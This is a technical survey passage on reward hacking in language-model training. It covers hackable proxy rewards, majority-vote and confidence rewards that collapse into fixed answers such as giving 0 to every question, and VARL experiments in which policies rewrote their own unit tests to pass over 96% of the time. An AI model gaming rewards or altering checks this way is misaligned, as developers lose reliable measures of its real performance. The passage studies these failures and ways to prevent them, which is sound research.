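When a judge's opinion is the only feedback available, it matters which imperfect judges are safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

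Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is safe if the robot only picks one of the eight possible sets of rooms, because this proxy never ranks a worse set above a better one. A proxy that assigns value only to the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together.

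Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and kitchen, for a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1. Another always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time, for a true value of 1.5 and a proxy score of 1.5. The proxy scores the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores them all the same. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't avoid this problem.

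The reason is that a tiny change can break a tie. Suppose a judge of water-pipe reports scores clarity and ignores evidence. It gives the same score to two policies that write equally clear reports, even if only one uses sound evidence. If the policy without sound evidence then writes very slightly clearer reports, it gets a higher proxy score while remaining much worse.

Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of a model, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition their theorem needed. The policies' average behavior, measured by how often they visit each state and take each action there, must not lie on a single line. If it does, as it always does with two policies, a proxy can only rank the policies as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rate them all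 equal. Even where an unhackable proxy exists, the theorem gives no way to find it without knowing the true reward.

The negative result is the relevant one for language models because they vary continuously and sample at random, although its proof covers only finite environments. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never come near either policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. Under it, even an answer key in mathematics is hackable if one also cares about sound reasoning. The theorem therefore can't distinguish a judge with a good anchor from a judge with none. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure how far training gets before the true reward falls (the fitted curves come later, with model judges).

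Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow from the economics of employees whose bosses can measure only part of their work. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's real goal. They prove that the agent never puts more effort than it should into the uncovered qualities, and usually puts in less.

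For example, an agent might divide its effort between clarity and evidence, which are equally valuable, but be evaluated only on clarity. Suppose the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent weighs the evaluation and the real goal equally, it gives clarity 80% of its effort instead of 50%, and total quality falls by about 5%. If it responded only to the evaluation, it would put no effort into evidence, and total quality would fall by 29%.

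The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that this distortion is unavoidable for any finite evaluation, as the paper claims. The proof gives the uncovered qualities a reward weight of exactly zero. A single overall score is also a finite evaluation, and it would cause no distortion if it weighted clarity and evidence equally. The distortion comes from qualities missing from the score, and whether a model judge leaves any out is an empirical question. I would also disregard the paper's index for predicting which measured qualities get too much effort.

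If the evaluation gave clarity a weight of 0.9 instead of its true value of 1, the index would predict too little effort on clarity, but clarity would still get 78% of the effort.

Their second theorem applies the same reasoning to agents with many tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 40 tools form 780, so if many pairs can fail in their own way, increasing the number of checks only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of the problems. This is a reasonable worry for the migration agent, but comparing the old and new databases would catch many of those faults at once, whichever pair of tools caused them.

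### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The results so far treat a wrong score as a fixed defect in the objective. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, ask instead what wrong scores do to one training update, which combines many prompts. They study majority vote, in which the most common answer among a model's own attempts stands in for the known answer (the next section covers training runs of this kind). On each batch they compare the majority-vote update with the *gold update*, the one that known answers would have produced:

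$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the majority-vote update. The remainder, E⊥, is at right angles to the gold update, and its length relative to the gold update is the *misdirection*, R⊥. Moderate shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, but misdirection moves the model away from the direction of the gold update.

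How much misdirection survives depends on whether the errors on different prompts push the same way:

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

B is the number of prompts in the batch and ε is the share with wrong labels. The typical size is $s_e$ for one prompt's sideways error and $s_g$ for one prompt's gold update. The average alignment is $\rho_e$ between pairs of errors and $\rho_g$ between pairs of gold updates, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones.

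Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, errors and gold updates are equally large, and gold updates are aligned at 0.02. The table gives the misdirection and the resulting angle from the gold update if there is no shrinkage.

| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors aligned at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 (13°) | 0.35 (19°) |
| 10,000 | 0.04 (2°) | 0.30 (17°) |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of prompts, while the shared part of the gold updates grows in proportion to that number. A large enough batch therefore makes these errors negligible by comparison, however common they are. Errors with even a slight common direction grow as fast as that shared part, and here no batch size can bring the misdirection below 0.30.

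Wilson and colleagues tested which kind majority vote makes by computing the majority-vote and gold updates from the same answers to math problems, using five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Two gold updates from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. A majority-vote update and a gold update from separate halves had about the same similarity, 0.36 to 0.83. After correcting for the noise from sampling prompts, they estimated the similarity between majority-vote and gold updates at 1.00 to 1.01 for every model. (The estimate can exceed 1, although the true value can't.) The uncertainty ranges for the two Llama models reach down to 0.92 and 0.94, so a real difference of around 20° is possible for those two.

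The errors matched the formula. On one 4-billion-parameter model, gold updates had an alignment of 0.022 on prompts where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong, while the errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the level of a random reward. In batches of 64 or more, a prompt's own label accounted for under 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of the 76 prompts where the majority was wrong.

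These comparisons leave out prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, because the gold update for them is zero. Majority vote can still update the model on these prompts. Including them raised misdirection on the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.43 to 0.75, although the corrected similarity stayed close to 1. On hard tasks, where groups often fail entirely, more of these updates would have to cancel out.

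The experiment most useful for understanding other kinds of feedback corrupted correct labels in two ways. One version flipped labels at random. The other flipped about the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The table gives the corrected similarity to the gold update on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
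|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shrink the expected update but don't change its direction. At a 30% error rate, the update keeps 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its size. With the length rule at the same error rate, the update points slightly away from the gold one, so the model would on balance get worse at the task. Knowing that a judge is right 70% of the time is therefore little help in judging whether it is fit for training.

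A model judge applies the same preferences to every prompt, so its errors are likely to be shared across prompts. Wilson and colleagues tested one learned reward model on the math problems and found its errors strongly aligned, at 0.054, but its update was still close to the gold update, with a similarity of 0.98. They measured this at the start of training, before the policy could adapt to the judge. Tiwari and colleagues' results from training against judges show how badly training can go later.

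Even for majority vote, good agreement at each step did not lead to the same final model as training with known answers. Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on 500 held-out problems. After 20 steps, the accuracy of its most common answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority vote and to 84.5% with known answers. Single-attempt accuracy improved by more similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with majority vote and 26.2 with known answers. At an earlier checkpoint, doubling the batch did not close the gap. Errors also accumulated across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were short and used one model, from a family that can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

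In open-ended tasks, a judge's errors are probably the harmful kind. If a judge overrates reassuring career advice, it will do so for the accountant and for nearly everyone else who asks, so adding more people's questions to the batch won't help. A migration agent that practices on the same few databases will keep meeting the same errors, which Wilson and colleagues expect to be harmful even when the errors start out unrelated. Nobody can compute a gold update for career advice, so the alignment of a judge's errors there is unknown. Developers could estimate it by having experts score a sample of answers and checking whether the judge's mistakes favor the same kind of answer across questions.

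## Rewarding agreement when the known answer is hidden

One possible substitute for a known answer is agreement among a model's own attempts at a problem. Researchers usually test this on problems with known answers. They hide the answers during training, reward the model when its attempts agree, and afterwards use the answers to measure whether it improved. Agreement is a weak candidate for an anchor because the same model produces both the work and the answers used to judge it.

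### Turning a vote into a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, and the most common answer becomes the label.
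3. Of the 64 solutions, 32 go into training. Each earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the policy, which then produces the votes for the next round.

Suppose five solutions in a group of eight share the same wrong answer and the other three are right. The mean reward is 5/8. Before normalization, each wrong solution gets an advantage of 1 − 5/8 = +3/8 and each right one gets 0 − 5/8 = −5/8. With known answers, the right solutions would have gotten +5/8 and the wrong ones −3/8, so the vote exactly reverses the update.

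The vote does less damage when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose two of eight solutions share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks the shared wrong answer as the label, but the other five wrong solutions still correctly receive a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they began training a 7-billion-parameter math model on AIME 2024, the vote found the right answer to only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

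The 92% is weak evidence that the rewards were useful, because only about 13% of that model's solutions were right. Giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked the rewards in a similar run on MATH problems. About 94% were correct throughout training, but by the end, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, which make wrong answers more likely.

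### Rewarding confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward the policy for being confident. One such reward is the average log probability that the policy gives to its own tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the solution. The reward is −0.105 if the policy gives every token a probability of 0.9, and −0.010 if it gives every token a probability of 0.99. A related reward favors low entropy, meaning that the policy concentrates probability on few possible next tokens. A third, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely.

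*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority vote with four confidence rewards and found that they failed in different ways. A reward that multiplies the token probabilities favors short solutions, since 100 tokens at 0.99 give 0.37 and 200 give 0.13, and the policy trained on it learned to write too little. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but repeated text is easy to predict, so policies trained on the two entropy-based rewards learned to repeat themselves. Self-certainty and majority vote degraded most slowly.

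Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also reward agreement, but step by step. They sample several solutions and collect the final answers. After each step of a solution, they calculate which of these answers the model now finds most likely. The reward is higher if most steps point to the solution's own final answer, and if any steps that point elsewhere come early. Correct solutions tended to have this pattern. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with known answers. But if every solution ends in the same answer, every step counts as consistent because there is no other answer to compare. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable steps to keep the answers varied.

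### How large the gains are

Zuo and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Mehrish and Vascon (2026) ran a broader comparison in *CoRE*, covering seven models and 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Majority vote raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on average. Their own method, which also uses the model's confidence and the similarity of the reasoning, raised it by 21.7 points. With voting, however, the same 7-billion-parameter model again got worse on GPQA, falling from 23.5% to 21.2%.

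The trained policy can also outperform the vote that trained it. In one run by Zuo and colleagues, the trained policy's single attempts were more than 20 points more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. The labels improve as the policy does, and Wilson and colleagues found that label errors on different questions partly cancel.

Some of the gain probably isn't better mathematics, though. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each part. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so it was probably failing many easy problems for reasons other than difficulty, such as rambling or formatting its answers badly. On the easiest problems, training cut the average solution from 2,339 tokens to 624 (the limit was 3,072) and raised accuracy to 71.2%. An unfinished solution has no final answer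 to match the vote, so rewarding agreement can fix this kind of failure without teaching any mathematics.

### How the runs collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems. At first, rewarding agreement with the majority vote improved accuracy on other tests about as fast as rewarding agreement with known answers. Accuracy in the majority-vote run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with known answers kept improving. By the time of the collapse, the majority-vote model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

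A policy that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward, because its answers always agree. The reward can't undo this collapse, because every advantage is zero when all the rollouts in a group agree.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a general 3-billion-parameter model on science questions, using majority vote as the reward. By step 846, the model was answering 0 to every question. In two solutions printed in the paper, it correctly works out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and correctly derives the top speed of a wheel, but both times it gives 0 as the final answer and earns full reward. A process judge that checked only the individual calculations might also have approved these solutions, but one that compared the final answer with the reasoning would have caught the problem.

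He and colleagues tried to fix the problem by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for all five rewards. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

They also prove a result that explains why voting reinforces whatever the model already prefers. If each round of training ran to its optimum, with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the previous round's policy, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction, and the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

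The theorem assumes that each question's majority answer never changes, so it explains how a policy gets stuck on a wrong answer but not how it comes to answer 0 to every question. A policy that settled on a different answer for each question would earn just as much reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a policy gives the same answer to every question when that is easier to learn than solving the problems.

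Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied how soon a question gets stuck on one answer. In their simplest model, two answers lead at the start, and the chance that the runner-up overtakes the leader is approximately

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where g is the initial gap between the two answers' scores, η is the size of each training step, σ measures the noise from sampling the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their simulations the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce that to about 15%. Slower training therefore protects a right answer that starts ahead, but makes a wrong one that starts ahead more certain to win.

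In a real network, raising the score of one answer also changes the scores of others, and this formula fits badly. Hwang and colleagues built a simulation that accounts for this effect and tested it on multiple-choice questions with three models. Using measurements made before training, the simulation predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes did. In the 1,792 questions where one answer had reached a probability of 95%, the leading answer never changed during further training.

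### What predicts which way a run goes

The most important factor is whether the model's most common answer is usually right before training starts. If it isn't, collecting more votes doesn't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes errors caused by unlucky sampling from errors caused by the model preferring a wrong answer. More samples reduce only the first kind. If a model picks the right one of two answers 40% of the time, a vote of 33 samples is right about 12% of the time and a vote of 101 only about 2%. The larger vote also gives the same answer more consistently, so it looks more reliable to anyone who doesn't know the correct answer.

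Mistakes rarely win a vote when they are scattered across different wrong answers. Mehrish and Vascon identify the dangerous case as a systematic mistake that many solutions share, as with the five identical wrong answers above.

The model's earlier training affects both of these. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only a model specialized in mathematics made lasting gains with majority vote, and self-certainty collapsed in every setting. A general Llama model with 3 billion parameters got worse on math. After they trained the base version of that model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked reasoning, majority vote improved it substantially. Training on solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. They think success depends mainly on whether a model's reasoning supports its answers.

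Yet Zuo and colleagues had raised the same general Llama model from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500. They trained on the 500 test questions, while Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 separate ones, so both results may hold. In experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable over 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. They suggest that a policy can memorize answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere.

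In one of their tests, the vote was wrong on almost all of 32 problems, and the model still improved on two other benchmarks. Correct labels can't explain that improvement, which is another reason to doubt that early gains show the votes are accurate.

He and colleagues also propose using how long a model lasts before collapse to predict how much it will gain from ordinary training with known answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority vote gained more, and the test needed less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They say the test requires no known answers, but developers would need at least some to detect collapse, which the paper defines as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that known answers would give.

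Shafayat and colleagues could stop a run near its peak by checking it against known answers to about 170 problems, 1% of DAPO. Two of their other remedies used no known answers. Taking the labels from the starting model and never updating them kept training stable, because the policy could no longer change its own labels. Training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest agreement delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data.

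*TRUER* uses known answers to a separate set of problems to train a judge that can overrule the vote. It beat plain voting in all nine configurations that Shen and colleagues tried. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on one competition benchmark, a judge of the same size added 1.0 percentage point and a 4-billion-parameter judge added 3.3, so much of the benefit there came from the stronger judge. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to correct popular wrong answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, which helps when votes are scattered but not when there is strong agreement on a wrong answer.

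A model can also do better by checking its work than by voting if checking is much easier than solving. To test this, He and colleagues used a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model judged its own solutions. It exploited its own judgments early on, but after that its accuracy kept rising. The accountant's question, however, is about as hard to check as it is to answer.

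### When there is no answer to extract

A vote needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Many general tasks have no suitable rule, as He and colleagues note. They describe one method, EMPO, that groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the total. Suppose five of eight replies tell the accountant to try evening classes first, two say to enroll in nursing school, and one says to stay in accounting. The rewards are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, so training favors the most common advice. Vague replies are the easiest to match, so "it depends on your priorities" could become the equivalent of answering 0 for this task.

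Developers can also rephrase the question and reward the policy for giving the same answer. This penalizes advice that changes when the accountant writes "switch to nursing" instead of "retrain as a nurse". But a policy that gives the same answer to every question also passes. To catch it, developers need pairs of questions that should get different answers, such as the same request from someone aged 40 and someone aged 64.

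In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models for logical contradictions on tasks with no known right answer. In one case, a model acting as a judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Probability forecasts allow more precise checks. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the accountant will be working as a nurse in five years and a 60% chance that they won't. A trader could sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out $1 whatever happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. They found that more consistent forecasters also tended to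 be more accurate when scored against the real outcomes.

That correlation comes from forecasters that nobody had trained to pass the checks. Agreement among solutions also tracks accuracy before training, and the collapses above show how training can break the connection. A policy could pass several common checks by forecasting 50% for everything:

| Check | Requirement | Result if every forecast is 50% |
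|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes |
| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Passes |
| Combinations | P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | Passes |
| Conditions | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Fails, since 0.5 is not 0.25 |

Adding the last check catches this policy. But no set of coherence checks can catch every bad policy, because a forecaster that treats one invented future as certain would pass them all.

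The same is true of advice. Suppose the accountant earns $70,000 a year and nursing school costs $20,000 a year. The model estimates that the course takes one year and that the new job will pay $20,000 a year more. On those figures, retraining costs $90,000 in fees and lost salary, which the accountant would recover in four and a half years. The model recommends retraining however the question is phrased, and it forecasts an 85% chance that the accountant will be better off by age 50 and a 15% chance of the opposite. It sensibly advises a 64-year-old against retraining.

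Now suppose the course really takes three years and the new job pays only $5,000 more a year. Retraining then costs $270,000 and takes 54 years to pay off. Every answer passed the checks, but the advice was badly wrong financially.

Training on coherence could even remove the evidence of the mistake. If four related answers assume a one-year course and a fifth correctly says three years, the policy can earn the full reward by changing the fifth to match. Developers could have seen from the contradiction that something was wrong, but they would need the nursing school's course information to know which answer to correct.

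## Reference answers, human demonstrations and judges trained on checkable tasks

Existing human work is another source of outside information. A career adviser may have answered someone like the accountant, and an engineer may have written a report on another town's pipes. Developers can reward a policy for reasoning that leads to such a text, or for producing work that resembles it. They can also train a judge on tasks with known answers and hope that its judgment carries over to tasks that have none.

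### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a human answer

Suppose a dataset pairs each question x with a human-written answer a*, and the policy writes reasoning c before it answers. Good reasoning should make the human answer more probable. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method, JEPO, on this idea.

The policy's overall probability of giving the human answer is an average over all the reasoning it might write. Tang and colleagues want to raise the logarithm of that average, but they can't compute it exactly, and a few samples give a biased estimate of its gradient. So they use Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs:

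$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_c\big[\pi(a^* \mid x, c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c)\big]$$

JEPO raises the right-hand side instead of the left because samples can estimate it without bias. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write two pieces of reasoning, and the human answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The left side is ln 0.5 = −0.69 and the right side is −1.20. Averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the log narrows the gap. With two samples the right side becomes −0.95, and it approaches −0.69 as the number of samples grows. JEPO trained better with four samples than with one.

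The gradient of the one-sample bound has two parts:

$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) \;+\; \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x, c)$$

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reasoning, with the log probability of the human answer as the reward. In the example the rewards are −0.11 and −2.30, so training favors the first piece of reasoning. The second part trains the policy to reproduce the human answer after whatever reasoning it wrote. For short math answers, Tang and colleagues gave this part little weight because it encourages the policy to memorize answers even when the reasoning is bad.

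The reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, as with the confidence rewards whose collapse the previous section described, but the policy can't change the human answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for the likelihood of the policy's *own* response, given only when the response passed a check. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

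On MATH, JEPO did about as well on test problems as reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers, and slightly better with a 70-billion-parameter model, where it reached about 70%. Tang and colleagues then used Numina, a harder set of about 22,000 math problems, where their program could not check at least 40% of the answers, many of which are long expressions. JEPO improved a little more slowly than reinforcement learning when the program did the scoring, but finished slightly ahead when a model judge also reviewed the answers the program had rejected. A combined method, which used JEPO only when no rollout passed the program's check, did well on both measures.

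The third dataset contained proofs, which have no short answer. Models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to human-written test proofs than models given ordinary supervised training on proofs, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. This shows that the models got better at predicting human proofs, but they may or may not have got better at proving things, since nobody graded proofs that they wrote. Much of the gain came from the imitation part of the gradient, because test results stalled at a worse level without it.

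*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results on proofs and general instructions. The table shows the proof results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | Average log probability per token of the human proof | Length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 |
| Probability as reward | −1.286 | 470 |
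| Log probability as reward | −1.112 | 9 |
| JEPO | −1.110 | 34 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | −1.113 | 5 |

Using the plain probability as the reward taught the model nothing. At an average log-probability of −1.287 per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of around 10⁻¹¹², so every rollout gets a reward of effectively zero. Using the log-probability instead fixes this, but the policy then stopped reasoning almost entirely and ended up level with supervised training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, longer reasoning went with a lower probability of the human answer, which would push the policy to write less. Penalizing short reasoning kept it longer but made the results worse. Tang and colleagues did beat supervised training, but they trained for about ten times as long with larger batches, so the advantage may need much more computing. Because it led the policy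 to drop its reasoning, the log-probability reward is not much use for improving the steps of a long piece of work.

### Turning a reference into step scores

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, use a human answer to score the reasoning along the way:

1. The policy sees the question together with the known answer and writes several candidate explanations.
2. The method keeps the explanation after which the known answer is most probable. This becomes the reference reasoning.
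3. The policy writes ordinary rollouts without seeing the answer, and the method cuts their reasoning into equal pieces.
4. Each piece scores well if the reasoning so far makes some remaining part of the reference reasoning more probable.

For every piece but the last, the score is

$$r(z_i) = \max_t \Big[\log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\Big]$$

where q is the question, $p_i$ is the reasoning up to and including piece i, and $s_t$ is the reference reasoning from point t onwards. The second term repeats the calculation with the policy's reasoning masked, so that text which is probable anyway earns nothing. Take the earlier problem about packs of pens. If "12 pens make 4 packs" raises the log probability of "4 packs cost 4 × 2 = $8" from −6 to −2, that piece scores 4. The last piece gets the log probability of the known answer.

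P2S then averages these scores, giving later pieces more weight, and assigns the result to the whole rollout. Every token in the rollout therefore still shares the same advantage, even though the scores are calculated step by step. P2S uses the score only when every rollout in the group fails. This provides a training signal for groups that would otherwise have none, but it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a rollout.

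Zhong and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, and on medical questions. Three model judges decided whether its answers matched the reference answers. On DROP, average accuracy was 70.7% with the step scores and 68.4% without them. When they picked the reference reasoning at random from the candidates, accuracy fell to 66.2%, so using poor reference reasoning was worse than using no step scores. On the medical questions, P2S reached 24.3%, compared with 21.8% for the untrained model. All the reference answers were at most 50 characters long, much shorter than a report of several thousand words.

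### Good answers that differ from the reference

Even in mathematics, a correct answer in an unexpected form can fail a check. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit in which four setups of common answer-checking programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the known answer. Likelihood rewards are stricter still, because they count only the probability of one exact text. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that giving credit for every equivalent answer would mean listing them all, which is usually impractical. In their Numina runs, reinforcement learning with the checking program made the policy more accurate without making the reference answers any more probable, so a likelihood measure did not detect the improvement.

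Suppose an adviser told the accountant to "take evening classes first", and the policy's reasoning leads it to prefer "night" to "evening". It gives "evening" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other three words 0.9. The product of these probabilities is 0.007, compared with 0.66 if "evening" also had 0.9, so preferring a synonym lowers the reward by 99%. *RLPR* (2025) averages the word probabilities instead, which gives 0.68 compared with 0.90, a reduction of about a quarter. However, a missing "not" would also lower the average only a little.

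*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes letting the policy finish its own answer and then measuring the probability it assigns to the reference answer. After writing "take night classes first", the policy may assign a high probability to "take evening classes first" because the advice is the same. This relies on the policy to recognize a paraphrase, and an answer that listed every option might make any reference look probable.

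None of this helps when a good answer disagrees with the reference. If the adviser recommended nursing, a sound argument for staying in accounting would make the adviser's answer less probable, however the developer computed the reward. Collecting answers from several advisers would help. Rubrics written from reference answers could also help, because they can credit shared points instead of shared words. The problem is worse for the water-pipe report, because two good reports on the same town could share few sentences.

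### Learning to resemble human work

A collection of demonstrations can show what good work looks like without requiring the policy to match any one of them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine demonstrations with a checkable reward in a method called VARL. They train a *discriminator*, a model that guesses whether an output came from the demonstrations or from the policy, and keep training it alongside the policy. The reward is

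$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(y)$$

where D(y) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is a demonstration. This is a correctness gate like those described earlier.

If a feature appears in a share ρ of the demonstrations and a share π of the policy's outputs, an ideal discriminator that uses only this feature scores outputs that have it ρ/(ρ + π). In one experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy that gave more than 50% of its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The discriminator would score an ominous story 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. Once the policy's share of ominous stories fell to 10%, both kinds would score 0.5 and the scores would no longer push the share down. A fixed judge that scores ominous stories higher would keep rewarding them.

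VARL training raised a model's accuracy at fixing bugs in code from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as those people make. Training on the unit tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. For stories, the check was a model judge that compared each story with a human one, which makes this experiment the closest to open-ended work. According to a different, stronger judge, the share of stories that beat the human version rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the first judge alone did marginally better on this measure but produced much less varied stories. The discriminator read summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read full stories, it relied on their length, and training became unstable.

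Damani and colleagues also tested VARL on a task where the policy can cheat. The policy solves an arithmetic puzzle and returns two files, its solution and the test for that solution, so it can pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini instead of people, and 10% of them cheated this way. Policies trained only to pass the test cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. The VARL policy cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the policy could not alter the test.

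Cheating did rise briefly around step 30 of the VARL run before falling back. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the solution. The formula supports this explanation when cheating is common. If 90% of the policy's passing solutions cheated, a cheating solution would score 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. But if only 1% cheated, the scores would be 0.91 and 0.48, so an ideal discriminator would push cheating back up towards the 10% in the demonstrations. Perhaps the real discriminator used other details to recognize the policy's cheating, or the policy cheated too rarely by then to learn from it. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL will not always prevent reward hacking, but say it can discourage it when the demonstrations contain desirable behavior.

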